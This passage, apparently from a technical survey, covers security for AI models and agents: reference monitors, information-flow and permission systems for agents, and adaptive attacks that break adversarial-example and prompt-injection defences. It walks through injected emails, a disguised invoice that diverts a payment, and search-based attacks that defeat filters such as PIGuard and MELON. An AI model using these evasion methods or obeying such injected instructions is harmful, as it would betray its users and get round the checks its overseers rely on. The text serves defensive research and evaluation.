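The theorems show that some models defeat every filter of a given kind. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Goldreich made a similar argument about random oracles. The theorems rule out a filter that works on every model without access to its internals, but the paper's conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved" with external filters goes further than the theorems do. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces models that look for puzzles in their prompts,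 and a filter that fails against a specially built model may still stop most attacks on an ordinary one.

### Why "harmful output" has no such theorem

The theorem about output filters comes closest to covering harmful text. Ball and colleagues assume a "harmfulness oracle" that measures how harmful any answer is and that neither the model nor the filter can consult. In the proof, they can choose both the oracle and the model, which is enough for an impossibility theorem because one counterexample refutes a general guarantee. A safety guarantee would have to hold for the standard of harm that people care about, and as Rando and colleagues complained, nobody has written that standard down.

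The definitions that work avoid this problem by comparing two cases. The definition of secure encryption compares the encryption of a message with the encryption of zeros. Differential privacy compares results computed with and without a person's record, so nobody has to decide which facts about that person are sensitive. Certified robustness compares a model's labels for two similar images, so nobody has to define the correct label. A request for bomb instructions has no obvious second case that would show how the model should answer. Researchers could require a model to reveal little more than a safe reference model does, but they would then have to choose the reference. A model trained without any chemistry would be a safe reference, but it would be useless to a chemistry student.

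Attempts since 2025 to define attacks on language models more formally have not settled what counts as harm. Ball and colleagues represent harm with an oracle but do not define it. The attack games in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) make an attacker's success measurable, but a game about harmful text still needs a rule for deciding who has won. That rule is easier to write for actions, such as sending a file to a stranger, and the software around a model can enforce it.

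For text, a definition may not be enough to solve the problem. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering outputs would be trivial if harm were easy to recognise, so the cases that matter are those where it is hard. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients. They argue that carrying out a plan is sometimes the only way to find out how harmful it is.

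## Security by system design, from operating systems to AI agents

A language model that manages someone's mailbox may read a message with an instruction to forward the mail to a stranger. Nobody can prove that the model will ignore this instruction. Researchers in systems security often have to work with parts they can't trust. They usually make a small part of the system trustworthy, send every request through it, and assume everything else will fail.

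### The reference monitor

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computer. Some of them could run their own programs, so an enemy agent among them might take over the operating system and read everything. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that commercial systems could not withstand such an attack, because their designers had prepared only for accidents. The panel saw little chance of securing a system by adding protection after it was built.

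The panel also put little trust in attack testing. "Tiger teams" had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Anderson points out that even a failed attempt would have proved little, because the result depends on the team's skill.

The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program's memory. Programs must have no way to bypass or change the monitor, and it must be small enough for people to examine completely. If a malicious program tries to open a secret file that its user isn't cleared to read, the monitor refuses. The decision depends only on the user's clearance and the monitor's code, however the program is written. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on that code and the hardware beneath it, instead of everything that runs on the machine.

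Similar ideas came from Multics, an early multi-user operating system. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed five principles in 1974 that he saw reflected in its design. A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, and economy of mechanism keeps the checking code simple. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to get in. Least privilege gives each program only the rights it needs, which limits the damage when a program fails.

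### Grading secure systems

In 1983 the US Department of Defense turned this approach into a grading scheme, the Orange Book. Its classes ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1. Class C2 required individual logins and records of what each user did. Class B3 required a full reference monitor, and A1 added a formal specification of the design.

The higher classes took so long to reach that products could be out of date before they were certified. Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, later led a project at Digital Equipment Corporation to build an A1 system. The company worked on it for most of the 1980s and cancelled it in 1990, before the evaluation was finished, because it expected too few sales. Lower classes were easier to reach but could mean little in practice. Windows NT 3.5, for example, received a C2 rating in 1995 for a configuration without a network connection.

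The Common Criteria, an international scheme from the 1990s, replaced the Orange Book. The manufacturer states what its product protects against and pays a licensed laboratory to check the claims. The levels from EAL1 to EAL7 measure how thoroughly the laboratory has checked, so a product can receive a high level for a very modest claim. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, more than two and a half years after its release. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the underlying requirements assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which excludes the hostile user Anderson's panel was worried about.

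Critics also complained that laboratories evaluating products at the middle levels spent most of their time on the manufacturer's documents and looked at only a sample of the code. A company could therefore improve its result by writing better documents. Each certificate applied to one exact version, so a customer who installed a security update might no longer be using the certified product.

### What the seL4 proof covers

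Anderson's panel had recommended starting with a precise model of security and refining it step by step into a working mechanism. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia did this for seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C code. They wrote a mathematical specification of how the kernel should respond to every request, and proved that the C code never does anything else. A program checked every step of the proof, as with machine-checked proofs in cryptography. This went further than even the highest level of the Common Criteria, which requires formal proofs only about the design.

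The theorem rules out classes of flaws that attackers have used against other kernels, such as writing past the end of a buffer. It assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code work correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors and showed that the kernel enforces its access rules. These proofs don't cover timing leaks, which the Spectre attacks of 2018 exploited in most modern processors.

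The kernel took about two person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20, though nearly half of that went into tools that other projects could reuse. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144. The kernel has only 8,700 lines of code, and verifying a whole operating system this way would take far too much work, since one can have tens of millions of lines. The proof is worth the effort for the kernel because the kernel can isolate all the other programs on the machine from one another, even if nobody has verified them.

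The seL4 kernel cannot check whether a program uses its rights sensibly. If an email program has the right to send messages, seL4 will not stop it from sending the wrong message.

### Applying the principles to models

Papernot compared machine learning with Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles and two more that they had mentioned, work factor and compromise recording.

| Principle | What it requires | What Papernot found in machine learning |
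|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Simple protection | Difficult, because many weaknesses come from the training method itself |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refusal unless a rule permits access | A model could withhold uncertain answers, but attackers can adapt to the threshold |
| Complete mediation | A check on every access | Owners often can't verify where their data came from |
| Open design | No reliance on a secret design | Attackers can imitate a hidden model by querying it, then practise on the copy |
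| Separation of privilege | Two keys instead of one | Several parties can train a model without pooling their data |
| Least privilege | Only the rights a task needs | A server can compute on encrypted inputs that it can't read |
| Least common mechanism | Little sharing between users | Untrusted users could get a slower, more robust model |
| Psychological acceptability | Protection that is easy to use | Explanations can help people accept a refusal |
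| Work factor | Attack costs compared with the attacker's resources | Most recent research ignored these costs |
| Compromise recording | Reliable records of break-ins | Difficult, because few tools connect a model's answers to its training data |

A reference monitor for a model would have to decide which queries to accept and which answers to release. Papernot considers this hard because many services let almost anyone send queries, and nobody has a precise rule for a valid input. The monitor could release only confident answers, but attackers can also raise a model's confidence. A monitor that uses confidence would rely on the model it is supposed to guard, which Anderson's design avoids.

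Software testers often measure how many lines of a program their tests have run. A single input to a neural network runs nearly every line of its code, because the code mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, so testers can infer almost nothing from this measure about what the model has learned.

For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They often found the flaws in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If the first model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model received data unlike anything it was meant to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

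Even when the researchers knew everything about a system, they seldom broke it on their first attempt. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Altered objects also tended to fool a model in some frames of a video but not in others, so a system could treat inconsistent answers as a sign of attack.

Some standard security practices did not work well for machine learning. Programmers normally reject invalid inputs, but a car's vision system would have to distinguish a printed stop sign from a real one. No simple rule does this, and a second model added for the purpose may be just as easy to fool. Updates were slow because other software depended on the old model's outputs, so engineers sometimes had to run the old and new versions side by side. Engineers also preferred to rely on secret designs, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle.

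Evtimov and colleagues recommend leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with defences that engineers can replace quickly. They don't name the systems they describe, so outsiders can't check their observations, but the advice suits AI agents particularly well.

### An email assistant reads a hostile message

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as functions that read a mailbox, send a message or pay a bill. The model can only write a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request. This software can check every request without analyzing why the model made it.

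Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft, called FIDES. Their example is a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a prompt injection that tells the assistant to send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. FIDES can handle the task as follows:

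1. The planner, which is the language model that chooses the tools, sees the user's request and asks for the recent emails. The software labels the request as trusted.
2. The software labels the text of the emails as untrusted and stores it under a name such as "emails_0". The planner sees only this name.
3. The planner asks a second language model, which has no tools, to summarise "emails_0". This model reads the attacker's instruction but can only return text, which the software stores as "summary_0", also untrusted.
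4. The planner asks the software to send "summary_0" to the manager. The software checks that only trusted text influenced the choice of tool and recipient, then inserts the summary and sends it.

The planner may also open "emails_0" and read it. If it does, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software blocks any consequential action it then requests. This rule gives the guarantee, whatever the hostile email says. The guarantee assumes that the user is honest, the labels are right, and nobody has tampered with the models or the tool descriptions.

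A second set of labels records who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both, and the software can block sending the summary to anyone else. Without exceptions, this rule would also block the honest request in the example whenever the manager had not received all the original emails. Costa and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker policy, under which the user's own request can justify sharing the data.

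The attacker can still influence the summary. The second model may follow an instruction to leave it empty or to say that the project is on schedule when it isn't. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of outside emails.

Some tasks also require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. For example, a user may want the assistant to create a calendar entry if any email proposes a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that answer. The attacker then controls one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction but enough to determine whether the assistant creates an entry. An attacker who can see which tools the assistant uses may also infer something about private data. Preventing this completely would rule out most useful tasks.

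Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 simulated tasks with 629 security test cases in an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES reduced this to 21 without its policy checks and to none with them. The last result depends on how the data is labeled. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, but a company would have to decide which fields to mark without knowing the attacks.

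FIDES made the assistant much less useful. When nobody attacked, the unprotected assistant completed an average of 84% of its tasks across the four settings, and FIDES completed 50%. In the office setting, which includes email, the rate fell from 75% to 59%. An ordinary assistant with the same policy checks averaged 42% across the four settings, so hiding the untrusted text from the planner helped. Some failures were mistakes by the model, and a stronger model made fewer of them. Others were unavoidable under the rules. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

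CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published earlier in 2025, separates the models more strictly. One model writes a complete program from the user's request before either model reads the emails. A second model extracts information from the emails but has no access to tools. The software checks where each tool's inputs came from.

### Permissions that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the assistant read everything but restricts the tools it can use. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first the rules permit only a search for this email. Alice's email asks the assistant to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so a language model proposes new rules that let the assistant read those emails and post on Slack. One of them tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but the software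 blocks this because no rule permits the assistant to send email.

The hostile email might also manipulate the model that writes the rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, therefore compares each new set of rules with the old one. If the new rules permit nothing that the old ones didn't, they take effect automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve them. In the tests, about 6% of the changes needed approval.

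The theorem offers little protection if the user approves every expansion of the rules. Shi and colleagues simulated such a user on AgentDojo, and Progent still reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The theorem can't explain this result, so the low rate must come mostly from the language model, which wrote sensible rules even after reading hostile text. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

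Progent doesn't prevent attacks that use only permitted actions, such as a product description that persuades the assistant to buy the wrong item. Like FIDES, it doesn't protect the text of an answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that people easily make mistakes when they write permission rules by hand. A kernel's access rules stay much the same from one program to the next, but an assistant needs different rules for almost every request.

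### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The figures for FIDES and Progent come from tests with hostile messages written in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against messages revised in light of earlier results. Its program starts with known attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed against the protected assistant. A language model then uses the ranking to suggest why some failed and writes a new message. After six rounds, the program keeps the best of the new messages. The attacker sees only the number of successes and isn't told which defence is in use.

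One of the defences, PIGuard, is a filter that removes suspicious sentences before the assistant reads them. It stopped all the fixed attacks, which were explicit instructions to transfer money. AutoDojo disguised the same demand as an ordinary invoice with an "updated" account number. The filter did not flag the invoice, and the assistant paid the attacker.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 attack cases. The last column gives the share of 57 tasks that the assistant completed when nobody attacked it.

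| Defence | Type | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
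| DRIFT | System | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | System | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | System | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | System | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack because it had to write new messages and could not reuse the fixed attack's. A real attacker could use either method, so the higher of the two figures is the fairer measure.

Ma and colleagues single out five defences that had looked strong against the fixed attack. AutoDojo weakened all of them except Progent. In the full results, CaMeL and ROPE held too. ROPE blocks a request if a sensitive value, such as an account number, comes from untrusted text. DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model to recognise hostile instructions, let through more than twice as many attacks under AutoDojo as under the fixed attack.

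Progent's result depends on the model behind the assistant. AutoDojo raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 3.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 2.8% to 4.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. These rates are low, but 7.7% is about one success in 13 attempts, which is a lot if the assistant can make payments.

The loss of usefulness also varies. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the assistant completed only 15 of the 57 tasks, compared with 38 without a defence. With Progent, it completed just two fewer tasks than without a defence, but the loss was much larger on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The same model completed 46.7% of those tasks without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive rules for each setting, and they cite an earlier test in which it completed no tasks.

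Vague requests are part of the reason. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list, Progent and DRIFT often allow it only to read, which stops the attacker but also keeps the assistant from doing the work.

These results have several limits. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and advise readers to ignore small differences. They left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which include email, because in about half of those cases the assistant completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and some newer ones resist these attacks without added defenses. AutoDojo succeeded in only 1.8% of cases against an unprotected Claude-Haiku-4.5. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

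A determined attacker could also practice for many more than six rounds. CaMeL's result would probably hold up against a stronger attack, because rewording a message doesn't change where an account number came from. Progent's rate is less certain to hold up, because it depends partly on how well a language model writes the rules after reading the attacker's text.

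## Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

A static evaluation tests a defence against a fixed set of attacks whose makers knew nothing about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence and designs something to defeat it. In the AutoDojo test, the PIGuard filter stopped every attack in the static evaluation, but 28% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could revise its messages.

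Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses a very bad cipher to explain the difference between a static evaluation, which tries only existing attacks, and one that uses attacks designed against the defence. The cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and the known attack moves each letter back by 13. That attack fails against a new cipher that moves letters by 14 places, so the new cipher would pass a static evaluation, but an attacker only has to move the letters back by 14. Carlini adds that stopping old attacks was no longer an achievement by 2018. The defences in well over half of the more than 200 papers on defending image classifiers already did so.

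Cryptographers can't easily overlook attacks designed against their defences, because their definitions of security cover every feasible attacker, including one who has read the paper. Most products in systems security have no such definition, but the field has long dealt with people who study a target before they attack it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that programs alone rarely find the best attacks on computer systems. Attackers use automated tools, but a person usually comes up with the new idea.

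Machine learning researchers were used to fixed test sets, which work well for measuring ordinary accuracy. If everyone scores their classifiers on the same 10,000 photographs, the results are comparable, and the photographs don't change when somebody builds a better classifier. The early attacks on image classifiers also encouraged this habit, because simple programs that followed the gradient broke classifiers far more effectively than any person could. An attack came to look like a standard tool to run on any defence.

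In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence has been completely specified, uses knowledge of the defence, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which also lose their value if a designer keeps adjusting the model to them.

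### How a defence can hide the gradient

Suppose a defence tries to remove small malicious changes to an image by rounding each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. The attacker may change each value by at most 8, as in the standard threat model.

A static evaluation would use images altered to fool the undefended classifier. If the attack raised a pixel value by 8, rounding turns this into a change of either 0 or 16. This disrupts the attacker's pattern, so many of the images no longer fool the classifier and the defence appears to help.

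The usual gradient search does even worse against the defended classifier. Both 100 and 100.1 round to 96, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The search has no direction to follow and stays where it started. The designers could truthfully report that an attack with full knowledge of the model had failed.

But the classifier behind the rounding is as weak as before. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when running the image through the model, but leaves it out when calculating the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it mostly points the right way because rounding barely changes an image. If the gradient shows that the number 100 should increase, the attacker raises it step by step. The rounded value stays at 96 until the number passes 104, then jumps to 112. The classifier's input has then changed by 16, although the attacker stayed within the limit of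 8.

Athalye and colleagues used this method against real defences. At ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, Guo and three colleagues had proposed five ways of transforming an image before classifying it, including coarser rounding and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy under their designers' attacks. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest to 0%, using the smallest distance bound the designers had considered.

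Randomness can hide the gradient too. One defence resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. An attack that works for one size and position may fail for another. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a random sample of sizes and positions at each step, which gives a direction that works for most of the 12,528 combinations. Accuracy fell to 0%, from 32.8% under the designers' own attack. The designers had called a stronger attack that would cover many more of the random choices "computationally impossible", but sampling avoids the need to try every combination.

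A third group of defences cleans up the image through a long series of calculations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. The attacker can often leave out the clean-up when computing the gradient, as with rounding.

A designer may hide the gradient without meaning to, so Athalye and colleagues list results that should make people suspicious:

- An attack that sees only the model's outputs succeeds more often than one with full access. The attacker with full access could have used the same method, so the full-access attack must be a poor one.
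- A single large step works better than many small ones, which suggests that the search is getting stuck.
- Random changes fool the classifier where the gradient search found nothing.
- Some attacks fail even without a distance bound, although the attacker could then replace the cat with a dog.

Thermometer encoding, another defence from the same conference, failed the first of these checks. It replaces each number with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A classifier that combined it with adversarial training was 80% accurate under its designers' full-access attack, but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples made for a different model. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone achieves about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to attack.

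Readers can check some claims without running any code. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits that supposedly kept over 60% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half of its full range. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can be right more than about 10% of the time on ten digits. Carlini changed one line of the test code, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers added a component that their paper had not described, and he broke the new version by changing another line. They revised it again, and he broke that version with another one-line change.

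### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

ICLR 2018 accepted 13 papers on defences, according to the slides for a talk by Athalye and colleagues. They examined the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no proof. Seven of these relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, always within the threat model that the designers had chosen. The table shows four of the six defences that were completely broken. The rows use different image collections and distance bounds, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

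| Defence | What hides the gradient | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | Jumps between codes | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | Rounding, compression and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long clean-up calculation | 46% | 9% |

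The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy against changes of up to 8 steps per number, and the other kept 15% against changes about half as large. These accuracies are modest, but Athalye and colleagues could not reduce them below what the designers had claimed. They note that the designers of both defences had used strong attacks in their own tests from the start.

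Other researchers took the criticism seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. It then tested thirteen recent defences from the three main machine learning conferences to see whether better tests had led to better defences. All thirteen were much less robust than claimed, and most added no robustness.

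One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, hid the gradient on purpose. Each layer of the model passed on only the largest 10% of its values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are the largest, so the output jumps around and the gradient at a single point is useless. Its designers tested it with images made for another model, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues consider this a weak attack, because two separately trained models can differ a lot internally. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary version from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of the version with adversarial training from 50% to 0.16%, so the defence had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

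Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image. Noise hardly changes the scores that a classifier gives an ordinary picture, but it usually changes those for an adversarial example. The designers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. But they tested it with standard attacks, which produce unusual pictures that the classifier mislabels either with extreme confidence or only narrowly. To attack the detector with a picture of a cat, Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture from another class, such as a dog, and altered the cat picture until the classifier's scores for the two were nearly the same. The detector caught at most 17% of pictures altered in this way. When the attack also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none, although it flags some ordinary pictures by mistake.

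The designers of these thirteen defences had mostly tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that papers often reused an attack that had been adaptive for an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one. Some of the tests were also unnecessarily complicated. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. All the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that didn't reply.

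Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences, but they had picked them to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail. They did report every defence they had initially selected, so they can't have left out any that survived. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

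### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who moved to language models mostly went back to static evaluation. They tested defences on published collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the state of research on image classifiers a decade earlier. In October 2025 they published adaptive attacks on twelve defences, and USENIX Security, a leading security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

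The twelve defences work in four ways. Three add text to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data. Three train the model on known attacks. Four are filters that look for malicious text. The last two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant still tries to use the same tools, the instruction to use them must have come from the data.

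All the attacks repeat the same loop. They propose some candidate messages, score the results, select the best and use them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues tried four versions:

- **Gradient-based attacks** calculate which changes to the text should help. Nasr and colleagues find them unreliable for language models and used this version on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model. It gets five tries in a session, sees the response and the score each time, and runs 32 sessions for each case. Its parameters are then adjusted to favour what worked.
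- **Search** leaves the attacking model unchanged. A database stores earlier messages, and the model reads some of them with their scores and writes improved versions. The search may query the defended system up to 800 times per case.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's actions as it read their text.

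The attacks' success rate was above 90% against most of the defences, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with search. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. With that information, the search soon found messages that take effect only when the assistant is working on the user's real request.

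Nasr and colleagues tested defences against prompt injection by running the search on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table gives the results for two of the four models they used. The last column shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the assistant completed with Gemini-2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed |
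|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show how little a static evaluation can reveal. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, even without a defence, so a designer who used that test could have reported a perfect score for any defence. An attack that used search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

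GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the headline result. No defence on it failed more than 81% of the time, and two failed less than half the time. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they did not test this. Their view is plausible because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot from run to run.

They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the plan before the assistant reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. All twelve defences therefore rely on the model, or a second model, to resist or recognise hostile text. This fits AutoDojo's result for CaMeL and suggests that adaptive attacks work better against some defences than others.

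Human attackers as a group still did better than the automated search in 2025. In the 29 cases that both the competition and the search covered, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Only three participants tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

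Automatic scoring can also mislead the tester. The reinforcement learning attack was supposed to make one defended model write a particular phrase. It raised its score by repeating a string many times, but this worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score was little evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

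### How much effort should the attacker get?

It is fair to test a defence with practically unlimited effort, even though real attackers have deadlines and budgets. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more secure than an equally robust one that takes one second. Carlini wrote that no reasonable threat model includes an attacker who can run 100 steps of gradient search but not 1,000. Even the attack on k-Winners-Take-All, with 100 steps of 20,000 gradient calculations each, needs only about 2²¹ calculations per image, far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ possible keys of AES-128.

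Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, as encryption does, but only if that amount exceeds what current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet this standard.

Testing a defence against a fixed amount of attacker effort can be especially misleading when the attacker has a copy of the model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) discusses defences meant to stop people from removing a downloadable model's safeguards by training it on harmful data. Researchers typically test these defences against a set amount of training, but an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep training it.

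These answers are convincing when a paper claims that a defence is secure. They are less helpful to a company deciding what to install, because many of its attackers will use simple methods, like the phishers who blurred a logo without computing a gradient. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are useful as one layer of defence against unsophisticated attackers.

A broken defence may still make attacks harder. In their tests with Gemini-2.5 Pro, the search typically needed 13 queries to succeed against the unprotected assistant, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, counting only the cases where it succeeded. PIGuard also blocked 29% of the attacks entirely, but the assistant completed only about half as many tasks with it.

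The competition results were more mixed. In one challenge with a version of Gemini-2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, with Gemini-2.5 Flash, the share was 9.3% without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants differed in skill and could submit as often as they liked, so these rates are at best a rough measure of how well the defences work.

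Designers who claim that a defence raises the cost of an attack could report that cost. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI did this for the safeguards of four leading models, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but it broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. In the area where Grok was weakest, $24 was enough. A price is more informative than a verdict of "secure" or "broken", but it reflects only the cheapest attack found so far, so it can fall without any change to the model.

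Attacks can prove a defence insecure but cannot prove it secure, and this limitation is the hardest to get around. Athalye and colleagues base their advice on it, and said in their talk that the purpose of an evaluation is to fail to show that the defence is wrong. Nasr and colleagues say much the same, and advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, since designers often know best where it is weak.

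The strength of the evidence from a failed attack therefore depends on how good the attack was, which is hard to judge from a paper. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on image classifiers with the best results from all of them combined. One well-known attack scored 90.9% of this optimum in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts. A designer who used the second library could in good faith report that a vulnerable model was robust.

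A test needs to cover a wide range of attacks as well as adapt them to the defence. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a test that omits an entire prompt injection technique can overstate security, however well it adapts the techniques it includes. Without a proof of security, the best available evidence is a long record of failed attacks, such as the one that supports AES.

### Who does the testing?

A defence's record against attack depends on outsiders who keep trying to break it. In early 2025, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues predicted in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that fewer outsiders would do so. In earlier research, mostly on image classifiers, outsiders had defeated more than 50 published defences. Schwinn and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen again with language models. Because the models are expensive to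 run and the attacks inefficient, they expected many researchers to lack the resources or the incentive to try.

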